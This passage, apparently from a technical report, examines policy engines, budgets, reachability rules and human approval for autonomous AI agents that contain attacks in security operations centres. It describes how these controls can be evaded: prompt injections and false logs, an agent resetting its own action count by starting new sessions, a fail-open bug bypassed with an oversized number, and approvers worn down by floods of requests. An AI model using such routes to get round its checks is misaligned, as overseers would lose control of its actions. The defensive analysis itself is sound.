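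Neither check helps when the evidence is genuine. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who trigger automated containment so that the defences disable the company's own access.

### Budgets for disruptive actions

A budget limits the damage an attacker can do by provoking containment, because the agent can take only a set number of disruptive actions before a person gets involved. Agent-Lock sets budgets per machine and per account over a period. Attackers can also use up a budget deliberately, for example by provoking five isolations of unimportant laptops and then attacking a sixth machine. When a budget runs out, the agent should therefore escalate to a person, who can approve more actions.

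Agent-Lock also escalates when the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds, so the first three go ahead and the fourth waits. Addington presents this as the answer to an attacker who has the agent kill a monitoring program and then change an access list, but the rule wouldn't stop that sequence, which has only two actions. It also wouldn't stop an agent that acts once every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour. A team needs limits over longer periods as well, and separate rules for dangerous combinations. It should also set a higher limit for laptops than for servers, since fast-spreading ransomware may require the agent to isolate many machines in a minute.

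Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in August 2026, offers a way to write such rules. It extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's earlier tool calls. The following rule, adapted from an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, lets the agent wipe a computer only if it has copied that computer's memory within the past hour:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"WipeHost",
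  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"CaptureMemory"::response {
    eventResource:   resource,
    input.host:      context.input.host,
    output.complete: true
  }
};
```

The line with "input.host" checks that both actions are on the same computer, so copying one machine's memory doesn't permit wiping another. The word "response" means that the copying must have finished before the wipe.

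InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that a limit can fail if it counts only completed actions. If a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and three requests for $2,000 arrive together, the total of completed transfers is still zero, so a rule that uses that total allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. An agent that sends 50 isolation requests at once could exceed a limit of five an hour in the same way.

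If the engine counts every request, including those it refuses, a confused agent could use up the budget without isolating anything. The engine could instead reserve a place in the budget when it allows a request and release it if the command fails.

AWS's managed service counts events within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so an agent that can start a new session can reset its own count. A SOC would have to assign the identifiers outside the agent and keep a separate count shared by all its agents. The service also can count events from at most the past 24 hours, so it can't enforce a weekly limit.

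Teams can be less certain about these rules because Cedar's solver can't analyse conditions that depend on earlier actions. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A team could keep its permanent prohibitions in ordinary Cedar, where the solver can still check them, and use Dogwood only for rules about order and quantity.

### Keeping monitoring and login systems reachable

A budget of five isolations an hour wouldn't have saved the factory's logs, because the agent needed only two. Agent-Lock has a separate rule for this. The team lists the core systems that monitoring and logins depend on, and the engine predicts which connections a sequence of actions would cut. If G is the map of the network and C is the list of core systems, the rule allows actions a₁ to aₖ only if

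**every c in C still has a path to the SOC's control systems in G − cut(a₁, …, aₖ)**

where cut(a₁, …, aₖ) is the set of connections that the actions remove. With the factory's log collector in C, isolating the first relay leaves a path through the second. Isolating the second would remove the last path, so the engine blocks it. Once someone has cleaned and reconnected the first relay, the engine would allow the same request.

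The map has to be accurate. If it shows a backup route that has been disconnected, the engine will allow the agent to cut the only working one. A path may also exist but be too slow to carry the traffic. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose trying each containment action on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server (which translates names into network addresses). They report no test of the simulation. It may reveal knock-on failures that a search for paths would miss, but it would also give wrong results if it were based on an outdated map.

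Their paper is also inconsistent about when a person must approve an action. One passage requires human approval for every change to infrastructure, while another allows reversible containment to run automatically after a second model has checked the reasoning.

### The Tier 0 guarantee and its price

Addington proves that Agent-Lock never executes a disruptive action aimed at a Tier 0 machine, provided that three assumptions hold:

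- The asset records label every Tier 0 machine correctly, with unrecorded machines counted as Tier 0.
- The tools do exactly what the engine expects, with no side effects outside its model.
- An attacker can alter at most one of the log records used in each decision, and can't alter Agent-Lock's code or the asset records.

The Tier 0 rule depends only on the action, the target and the asset records, so a log may change what the agent proposes but can't change the engine's decision on a given proposal. This holds however many log records the attacker alters, so the limit of one is stricter than necessary.

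The first assumption is much harder to satisfy. If the records list a domain controller as Tier 2, the guarantee doesn't cover it. The theorem also applies only to actions aimed directly at a Tier 0 machine. Isolating a less critical server could still cut off a domain controller behind it, and preventing that depends on the reachability rule and its map.

The sample code covers fewer actions than the theorem. The theorem's examples of disruptive actions are isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing an access list, but the code's Tier 0 rule checks only the first two. Someone who copied it could leave the agent able to change the access list on a domain controller. The code's evidence-trust check applies only to blocking a network address. The printed rules therefore don't provide the theorem's guarantee, though Addington calls them representative, so the full set may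 cover more.

Even a complete version prevents the agent from containing a Tier 0 machine that an attacker has taken over. The published procedure also doesn't alert anyone, because the engine pages a person only when it escalates. When it blocks an action, it returns an error to the agent and writes a log entry.

This situation is common in serious attacks. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of attacks directed by people, and that a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware in more than 35% of cases. These are Microsoft's own figures, and it sells a product for this problem, but attackers have clear reasons to target a domain controller, which stores the password data for every account and has to stay reachable from most of the network.

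Microsoft's product partially contains these machines, blocking the attacker's activity while logins continue. In one case that Microsoft describes, attackers took over a manufacturer's domain controller and created new administrator accounts. The product contained two accounts and the device the attackers were using, so they logged in with another account and tried to encrypt other machines from the domain controller. The product then contained that account and restricted the domain controller, which blocked the encryption on the machines it protected. This is a single success that the vendor chose to describe, but it shows a team can have options between full isolation and doing nothing. Microsoft keeps full automatic isolation for end-user workstations, according to documentation quoted in trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*.

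A team using Agent-Lock's approach could add partial containment to the catalogue as a separate action, with its own conditions for Tier 0. Any attempt by the agent to fully isolate a domain controller should then escalate immediately, so that the person on call at least learns of it.

### The 50-case test

Addington's 50 synthetic incidents consisted of 20 real threats with clear signs of malware, 15 harmless anomalies, 10 prompt injections and 5 sets of false logs that implicated internal machines. He built the incidents from a public dataset of network traffic and ran each one five times. The violation rates below count only destructive or incorrect actions that the agent executed.

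| Measure | No guardrail | Typed request only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats: correct response executed | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmless anomalies: violation rate | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Injections and false logs: violation rate | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid responses blocked | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6% |

Removing every violation in exchange for a drop of four percentage points in successful responses looks like a good trade when threats are obvious, as all the real ones in the test were. The test doesn't show how many valid responses the rules would block when the evidence is weak. Addington also tested only the checks on individual plans, so there are no results for the reachability rule, the budgets over time or the 60-second rule, which are the parts of the design that deal with sequences.

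Another of his experiments is hard to reconcile with the table. When he switched off the evidence-trust check, 8 of the 10 injections succeeded. Across the 15 cases in the third row, that would be a violation rate of 53% even if the agent handled all the false logs correctly. Yet the table gives a rate of 18% for the version with only a typed request, which should have had no more protection.

The percentages may have the wrong denominator. Each of the two violation rows covers 15 cases run five times each, or 75 runs, and no whole number of violations out of 15 or 75 rounds to 10%, 14%, 18% or 22%. If Addington divided by all 50 cases, the four percentages correspond to 5, 7, 9 and 11 cases. Nine violations would be enough to include the eight successful injections. This is a guess, but if it is right, the unguarded agent failed in 11 of the 15 cases with injections or false logs, or 73%.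 Agent-Lock's rates would still be zero, so its advantage would be larger than the table suggests.

### Following data from step to step

Checking an agent's past tool calls is a clumsy way to protect confidential data. Suppose an agent may upload incident reports to an outside service, but not the company's list of servers. A rule could deny the upload if the agent has copied the list into the report. If the agent first copies the list into a temporary file and then copies that file into the report, the rule has to connect both copies to the upload, and each further copy adds another event to track.

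Tether, which Sistla and colleagues published in November 2026, attaches a sensitivity label to each file. In their example, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive server list into it and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and denies the second because the report's label has changed.

Tether tracks the labels of files and the label of everything the agent has read so far. If σ(f) is the label of file f and T is the agent's own label, the main updates are:

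**After reading f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)**

**After copying f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ σ(folder of g)**

The symbol ⊔ means the stricter of two labels on a scale from public to secret. Each copy keeps the label of the original, so a single rule against uploading anything labelled above "public" works however many temporary files the agent uses.

The engine also has to determine what a command actually does, since a short script can read and send dozens of files. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the program's requests to the operating system, and holds any outgoing network traffic. It translates what it observed into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", then checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards them.

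Because the rules operate on a small set of defined actions, Sistla and colleagues could prove facts about action sequences of any length in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Cedar's solver, by comparison, analyses one request at a time. They proved that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory, provided that none was there at the start. This result depends on Tether translating each command correctly, which the proof doesn't cover but testing can support.

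In recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could follow, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). A model judge given the same policy caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. Tether's results probably overstate its performance, because the researchers refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. They also excluded runs with background processes and databases, which Tether can block but not yet follow. They judged that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other needed an understanding of content that no such engine has. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data can go.

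For a SOC, labels would be most useful for keeping customer data or passwords out of tickets and queries to outside services. They are less suited to deciding whether an agent may contain a threat. Tether's test policy prevents an agent from gaining higher privileges once it has read untrusted data. A SOC agent reads attacker-written text in almost every investigation, so a similar rule for containment would soon escalate nearly every containment action. Agent-Lock's scoring of the evidence for each action suits containment decisions better. Tether also doesn't count actions yet, so it couldn't enforce an isolation budget.

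### Predicting an unsafe state

All the rules so far wait until the agent proposes a forbidden step. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to intervene earlier by estimating where the agent is heading. Their method reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. From records of past runs, the method estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

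**P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)**

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times the agent moved from i to j, nᵢ is the number of moves from i to any state, and kᵢ is the number of states that could possibly follow i. Adding one to each count prevents the method from treating a possible move as impossible merely because nobody has seen it. ProbGuard combines these probabilities into the chance of never reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

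As an invented example for the factory, suppose past agents left the state "one relay isolated" 40 times. In 36 cases someone restored the relay, and in 4 the agent isolated the second one. Adding one to the count for each of these two outcomes gives an estimated risk of 5/42, or about 12%. If restoring the relay ends the danger, the chance of staying safe is 88%. A threshold of 90% would therefore trigger a warning as soon as the agent isolated the first relay, while there was still time to restore it.

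Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard could either stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning when the chance of staying safe is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |

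Stopping at the 90% threshold prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, largely because it kept the agent from finishing anything. The warning was a much better compromise, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

In a separate test on a driving simulator, a threshold of 30% produced no false alarms in safe runs, but a threshold of 50% produced them in 75% of safe runs, and a threshold of 70% produced them in every safe run. A SOC would have to tune its threshold on its own records, and a setting that worked for one kind of incident might be useless for another.

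A SOC might also have too few records. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per household task, but calculated that guaranteeing the learned model's accuracy would take at least 530. Few SOCs have hundreds of comparable runs by the same agent, and hardly any of those runs would include the rare outages that the method is meant to predict. The method also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so it doesn't account for anything missing from the chosen facts, such as an engineer already repairing the relay.

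Nobody has tested ProbGuard in security operations. For now, a SOC could use its predictions to warn an analyst early, but shouldn't let an agent skip the budget or the reachability rule just because the estimated chance of safety is high.

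## Checking rules at machine speed

Every check described so far takes time, and an intruder keeps working while the agent waits. The delay a SOC can tolerate depends on how fast attacks move.

### How fast attackers move

A common measure of attack speed is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer they control to another on the network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*. Palmer (2026), in *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*, gives CrowdStrike's later averages as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

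Columbus also collected measurements of other stages of an attack:

| What the figure measures | Time | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| First computer to second, fastest case | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike, 2025 |
| First access to data theft, fastest cases | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, February 2026 |
| Passing access to a second criminal group, median | 22 seconds | Mandiant, 2025 |
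| An AI agent's complete attack on a decoy system | 12 min 42 s | Amazon Web Services, July 2026 |
| An AI agent's change of tactics after a block | 29 seconds | CrowdStrike, October 2026 |

All these companies sell security products or services, and several of the figures are extremes. The 22-second figure is also less alarming than it looks, because Mandiant attributes the fall from more than eight hours in 2022 partly to intruders installing their partners' tools before handing over access.

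In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent hit a block, changed tactics 29 seconds later by turning to the domain controller, and extracted five password hashes (scrambled passwords that attackers can try to crack) within another 17 minutes. CrowdStrike estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, compared with dozens an hour for a person. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that the company tracked 26 such intrusions in 30 days.

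Defenders publish their own detection and response times less often. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure did so after AI agents ran most of an attack on its ticketing system in September 2026. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. Its response team of volunteers had to assemble in person, so a staffed SOC should be much faster.

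For planning, a SOC could treat 29 minutes as a typical case and 27 seconds as the worst so far.

### A time budget for one response

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls to investigate the finance laptop and contain the attack. The table breaks down the estimated time, excluding detection and the time the tools take to run.

| Step | Time each | Number | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses its next call | 3 s | 40 | 120 s | Within the 2–5 s that Addington gives for GPT-4 |
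| Policy engine checks the call | 54 ms | 40 | 2.2 s | Average measured for Agent-Lock |
| Model judge reviews the call | 2 s | 40 | 80 s | Assumption |
| Person approves the containment | 5 min | 1 | 300 s | Assumption |

The whole response takes 502 seconds, a little over eight minutes, and the policy engine accounts for less than 0.5% of that time. If detection took 19 minutes, as it did at the Dutch institute, the agent would finish about two minutes before an average intruder broke out.

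In the 27-second case, the agent would be far too slow even without the judge and the approval, because it takes two minutes to choose its steps. A faster policy engine wouldn't help. To stop such an attack, a SOC needs a conventional EDR rule that isolates the laptop immediately, with the agent investigating afterwards.

The team can easily reduce the delay the judge adds by having it review only the calls that change something. If four of the 40 calls do and the rest are searches, the judge adds 8 seconds instead of 80. But it would then miss an agent that leaks confidential data in a search sent to an outside service, so the team should have it review those searches too.

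### What the published latencies measure

Published delays for a policy check run from a few millionths of a second to about a tenth of a second, largely because the tests time different things. *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *AgentWall* (2026) describe engines that decide locally. *ARACDE* (2026) uses Cedar to control access to databases. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) holds each of an agent's outgoing network connections until a separate program approves it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) sends requests to one engine by four routes and includes the time to record each decision.

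| System | Test conditions | Delay per decision |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | Local decision with two database writes | 0.006–0.030 ms |
| *AgentWall* | A handful of requests on a Mac | 0.198 ms average |
| *ARACDE* | Cedar with 1 to 10,000 rules | 0.48 ms with one rule, about 1.6 ms with ten or more |
| Gopalakrishna | Connections within one machine | 4.3 ms median, 6.8 ms at the 95th percentile |
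| He and Yu | 10,000 simulated cloud requests on AWS servers | 12.4 ms median, 21.7 ms at the 95th percentile |
| Shaw | 15,400 calls on one laptop | 39.5–91.8 ms median, depending on the route |
| Agent-Lock | 50 synthetic incidents, with cached records | 54 ms average |

Even the slowest median, 91.8 ms, would add less than four seconds to 40 calls. The table omits Tether because Sistla and colleagues give no latency figures. They say only that recording each program's requests to the operating system slowed their experiments significantly, and they suggest replacing the recording tool.

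Gopalakrishna most clearly separates the time spent evaluating rules from other delays. Evaluating the rules takes 0.024 ms, less than 1% of the 4.3 ms total. The remaining time is spent identifying the program that opened the connection, exchanging messages with the approving program, and creating two digital signatures.

He and Yu found a different split, with 6.8 of the 12.4 ms spent in their policy engine and 2.1 ms spent fetching the facts it needed. But those facts were already in memory nearby, which is when checking the rules can be the slowest part.

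Sending a request to the engine and recording its decision can take longer than making the decision. In Shaw's tests, a check built into the agent's own code took a median of 39.5 ms. A gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, took 91.8 ms with the same engine and rules. Shaw ran everything on one laptop with an unfinished version of the software, so which route was faster is more informative than the exact times.

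*CATP* (2026) reports that enforcing a policy made a command about 60% slower, partly because the system saved every record to disk before continuing. The two database writes in *aiAuthZ* finish so quickly that they probably don't wait for the disk. This saves time, but a crash could then erase the record of an isolation that had already happened.

Many agents working at once are unlikely to overload a policy engine. *ARACDE* reports that Cedar handled 1,000 requests a second, 99% of them in less than 15 ms. The agent in the time budget makes a request about every three seconds, so Cedar could serve roughly 3,000 such agents at that rate.

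### Fresh facts cost more than rules

*aiAuthZ* cites a comparable system that takes 53 ms to look up an authorisation in a cloud registry, more than 1,700 times as long as its own local decision. To decide whether to isolate a machine, an engine may need the machine's tier, the change calendar, the account's role, the network map and a count of recent actions. Five such lookups in a row would take 265 ms, and repeating them for all 40 calls would add 10.6 seconds. At one second per lookup, the total would be 200 seconds. None of these studies timed a live query to a company's asset inventory, so a SOC should measure its own query times.

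Most designs avoid the delay by keeping a local copy, or cache, which may be out of date. Addington copies the asset inventory every hour and caches each machine's tier for 60 minutes. Suppose the hourly copy runs at 01:00, and at 01:01 somebody raises the payroll server from Tier 3 to Tier 1. If the engine reads the hourly copy at 01:59 and caches the old tier, it will keep using that tier until 02:59, even though a correct copy arrived at 02:00. In general:

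**maximum age = time between copies + cache lifetime + time before someone records the change**

For Agent-Lock, the first two terms total two hours if the cache draws on the hourly copy. Addington lists tests with outdated inventories and change tickets as future work, so there is no measurement of how often outdated data leads to a wrong decision.

A rough estimate suggests two hours is acceptable for tiers. With these settings, the engine would receive a change about an hour late on average. If a machine's tier changes once every two years, or 17,520 hours, the engine has the wrong tier about 0.006% of the time. Faster copying wouldn't have helped in the earlier payroll example, because nobody had updated the inventory.

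The same delay is much more dangerous for the change calendar. An emergency migration may start minutes after someone approves it, and its mass file changes are most likely to look like ransomware in the first hour. Approvals and counts of recent isolations change even faster, so the engine shouldn't cache them.

### Ways to save time

The simplest compromise is to use cached records for searches and fetch fresh ones before any disruptive action. In a response with four disruptive calls and five lookups per call, at 53 ms per lookup, fetching fresh records would add about one second in total. But the engine then depends on the sources of those records being available during an attack.

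Teams can also set a different expiry time for each kind of record, such as a day for a machine's owner and a minute for the change calendar. Shorter times mean more queries, and any expiry time allows some stale answers.

Running quick checks first saves time on requests that will be refused. Agent-Lock, for example, checks whether the requested type of action exists before it looks anything up. This order saves no time on allowed requests, because they have to pass every check. If the engine stops at the first failure, the log also contains only one reason for the refusal. Shaw's engine evaluates every rule and records a verdict for each, which takes longer but lets an investigator see every rule the request failed.

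The engine could make some decisions before an incident, for example by working out every night which machines the agent may isolate and storing the answers in a table. According to *Faramesh* (2026), a stored decision can be reused only if neither the policy version nor the relevant facts have changed. A new rule or a new tier must therefore trigger a fresh calculation, and if the trigger fails, the old permission stays in force. Stored decisions work well for permanent prohibitions, such as the one on domain controllers, but not for budgets, because every isolation changes the count.

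Parallel lookups take as long as the slowest one instead of the sum of them all. With five 53 ms lookups per call, 40 calls would then take an extra 2.1 seconds instead of 10.6. Running lookups in parallel also puts more load on the source systems, since the engine sends every query even when the first answer would have been enough to decide.

When a check is slow, the system can also hold the action until the answer arrives. Gopalakrishna's system pauses an agent's connection before any data reaches the destination. An approval covers only that connection, works once and expires. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the system closes the connection and refuses any later approval. Late approvals are risky in a SOC too, because the facts that led someone to approve an isolation may have changed. The engine should reread the records before carrying out any action that has waited more than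 a few minutes.

Delaying the agent's action does nothing to slow the attacker, so a SOC can have the agent isolate the suspect machine temporarily instead. The agent could isolate a laptop for ten minutes while the engine queries the live change calendar and an analyst looks at the evidence. Some healthy laptops will lose their connection during that time. This works less well for a payroll server, since restoring the connection won't necessarily repair a payment run that stopped halfway. The team also has to decide in advance whether the laptop reconnects or stays isolated if nobody answers in time.

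### When the engine gives no answer

A policy engine can crash, lose its network connection or time out while waiting for a record. When that happens, a fail-closed system refuses the agent's action, while a fail-open system lets it proceed, usually with an alert.

Shaw's tests show how an agent can cause such a failure. In Oathpost, the system Shaw built and tested, the code on one of the four routes couldn't process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more. If a rule limited a search to 100 results and the agent asked for 10³⁰, that code therefore never queried the engine. In fail-closed sessions it blocked the call but recorded no decision, while in fail-open sessions it didn't stop the call and only added one to a counter of missing decisions.

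A hijacked agent could choose such a number deliberately, so a fail-open setting can let it use an ordinary bug to bypass the rules. Shaw tested this bypass without a real agent, and an agent's own permission settings might still have stopped the call. But the system failed open by default, even for agents whose rules it was supposed to enforce. Anyone buying a policy engine should check this setting first.

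The setting also affects a safeguard in Shaw's design. Oathpost evaluates each request with two separately written engines and gives no decision if they disagree. A fail-closed system then stops the action, while a fail-open one would presumably let it proceed. To test the safeguard, Shaw introduced small faults into the engines' code. Of the 343 faulty versions that loaded, 228 made the engines disagree on at least one test case.

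The costs of the two settings depend on the action. Take the earlier invented figures, with a 19% chance that the attack is real and a half-hour wait for the on-call analyst if the agent can't act:

| Action while the engine is down | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 19% × $20,000 = $3,800 | 81% × $500 = $405 |
| Isolate a domain controller | At most 19% × $500,000 = $95,000 | 81% × $2 million = $1.62 million |

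Failing open is better for the laptop but far worse for the domain controller. A "fail open for laptops" setting does not work by itself, because it depends on the engine to distinguish the two.

A team can get close to it with account permissions. When the engine is down, the agent's requests could go through a backup account that has rights only over office laptops. The EDR would refuse any attempt to isolate a server. Nothing would cap the number of isolations, so the team should accept this only if isolating every laptop the account covers would be tolerable. The agent can keep searching logs through a read-only account, which keeps the investigation going for whoever takes over.

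An intruder may also crash the engine deliberately. This stops the agent from containing threats in a fail-closed SOC and removes the agent's limits in a fail-open one. With either setting, the team needs an immediate alert when the engine crashes.

### Rules that assume time to judge

Even an instant check would leave a harder problem, because many laws and company procedures assume that a person has time to consider a case before acting. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argues that existing frameworks cover human decision-makers, or at most narrow tools under direct supervision. An agent that plans and adapts raises questions those frameworks don't answer, including who is responsible for its actions, how to keep a fast response proportionate, and how to comply with "legal standards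 designed for human cognition".

Their main example is the law of armed conflict, which relies on people to weigh principles such as military necessity and proportionality. They ask how anyone can assure compliance if no person does the weighing. They don't conclude that a person must approve everything, and they cite research suggesting that agents in high-risk settings can sometimes follow the spirit of these laws without a person in the loop, and may avoid errors that people make under stress.

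Few company SOCs have to apply the law of armed conflict, but their procedures often rest on the same assumption. A change procedure may require a manager to consider the consequences before anyone takes a production server offline. In the time budget above, the manager has five minutes, probably in the middle of the night. That is enough time to click "approve" but may not be enough to find out who depends on the server. The company would then have followed its procedure without the manager properly considering the consequences.

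Dotterrer and colleagues also describe a circular problem. Organisations that don't trust agents delay using them, but policymakers need experience from real use to write sensible rules. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the same technology without waiting. The research agenda they propose would tackle these problems in parallel, and several items bear directly on fast containment:

- Training environments should give defensive agents the partial, noisy and delayed information found on real networks.
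- Researchers should find out how often people need to check an agent's work, and how an agent can flag decisions it is unsure of.
- Explanations should reach operators through the channels their team already uses, without overwhelming them.
- Governments should set a baseline for the risks of AI in operations, starting from existing frameworks such as the one published by the US standards institute NIST.

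The agenda discusses how often to check an agent's actions in offensive operations, but the question applies equally to defence. Checking every action gives up the agent's speed, while checking too rarely lets errors accumulate unnoticed. The agenda doesn't propose a specific frequency. It comes from three months of weekly discussions among four researchers at a US military institute, so it is a considered list of priorities, not a set of findings.

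An action envelope avoids the time pressure by having a person judge the case in advance. It is unclear whether that satisfies a law or procedure that calls for judgement about a particular case. A company that relies on an envelope should have its lawyers review it. The company should also record who approved each permission, what harms they considered and which conditions they attached. If an isolation later causes harm, the company can at least show that somebody considered the risk.

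## Human approval, override and shutdown

An action envelope lets people make many decisions in advance, but some still have to be made during the incident. A person can approve an action before it runs, supervise the agent and override it, or review the action afterwards. Security writers call these human in, on and out of the loop, but they use the terms differently. Ghanem uses "on the loop" for a supervisor who can veto or halt an agent working within an envelope. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of British guidance, seems to use it for an agent that needs approval at each step. A SOC should therefore specify in its procedures what the person does.

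| Mode | Suits | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Serious or hard-to-reverse actions that can wait | Isolating a payroll server, resetting every password | The attack continues during the wait |
| Override during | Reversible actions that can't wait | Isolating a laptop, blocking an address for an hour | Somebody has to notice the mistake in time |
| Review afterwards | Actions that change little or nothing | Searching logs, ranking alerts | The harm has already happened |

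An action can need less human control once its rollback has been tested. Ghanem would let an agent isolate a production machine under supervision if the SOC has tested automatic restoration, and would otherwise require human approval. He always reserves some decisions for people, including whether to change the envelope or switch off a security control.

### One approver's queue

Suppose one approver handles 15 requests an hour, or one every four minutes on average, and requests arrive at random. If the time per decision also varies randomly (following an exponential distribution), the mean time from request to decision is

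**W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

where μ is the number of requests the approver can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Requests an hour | Mean time to a decision | Time within which 95% get a decision | Share decided within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes | 57% |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 39% |
| 14 | 1 hour | 3 hours | 15% |
| 15 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

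Increasing approval requests from 12 to 14 an hour triples the delay. A single new escalation rule could cause this, and the risk is easy to miss because the two extra requests add only eight minutes of work. A person still approves every action, but most approvals now arrive too late to stop fast ransomware.

These are long-run averages, so a shift that starts with an empty queue may end before the mean delay reaches an hour. But one attack can trigger dozens of requests at once, which makes the delay longer than the formula predicts.

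At 14 requests an hour, adding a second approver to the queue would cut the mean delay from an hour to about five minutes. A single approver who spent three minutes on each request instead of four would cut it to ten minutes, which gives a busy approver a strong incentive to skim.

Fatigue may also make the approver less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Across 125 actions by a coding agent, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the system escalated 64% of all actions. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the system escalated everything.

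An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by first triggering harmless approval requests. In the simulation, after 50 such requests, a malicious action had a 40% chance of approval if the system escalated 88% of routine actions, and no chance if it escalated 26%. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, and no real reviewers took part. The results are still a good reason to check whether a SOC's approvers make more mistakes late in a shift.

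### Whether analysts catch an AI's mistakes

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site Securitylab, reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without the AI. The figure almost certainly comes from a Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025).

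Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each analyst's queue: one attack with a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The analysts with AI knew that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were correct.

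| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' error rate with AI | Error rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Attack, "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |

The "three times" figure is more exactly 2.7 and comes from the first row, which covers only the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Each queue contained five attacks, only one of them wrongly cleared, and across all five, analysts missed about 19% with AI and 18% without it. The AI's correct advice roughly offset its mistakes, and analysts using it flagged far fewer harmless emails.

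The 46% comes from one email per analyst, or about 26 people. The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts with AI saw the emails marked "malicious" first, so the wrongly cleared attack was always sixth or later, while the control group saw all emails in random order. A third group saw the emails in the same order as the AI group but without verdicts. Comparing those two groups could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono compares these error rates only with the control group.

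Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it. Analysts who reviewed only the "malicious" verdicts found 3.1 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, even with an agent that missed one attack in five. But analysts who saw everything caught about half of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. Without that review, the share of attacks missed would rise from about 19% to 30%. Microsoft sells the agent, so it benefits from Bono's conclusion.

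The third row matters more for containment because an agent usually proposes isolating a machine after a "malicious" verdict. Analysts in the trial accepted about half of the false "malicious" verdicts with or without the AI, which did not significantly increase that share. If approvers judged servers no better than the analysts judged emails, they would approve about half of all wrongful isolations.

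Evidence from a working SOC is more encouraging. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts overruled an AI assistant on seven tickets that it had marked malicious, and only one was a clear mistake by the assistant. In that case, a computer had contacted a legitimate address-lookup service that some malware also uses. The alert linked to a page about one such program, and the assistant treated that background link as evidence about the computer. But none of the seven disagreements involved an analyst finding an attack that the assistant had called benign, so either the assistant made no such mistakes or nobody noticed them. Such mistakes matter because attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared were the only emails on which Bono's analysts did significantly worse with AI than without it.

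The practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucination. One said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

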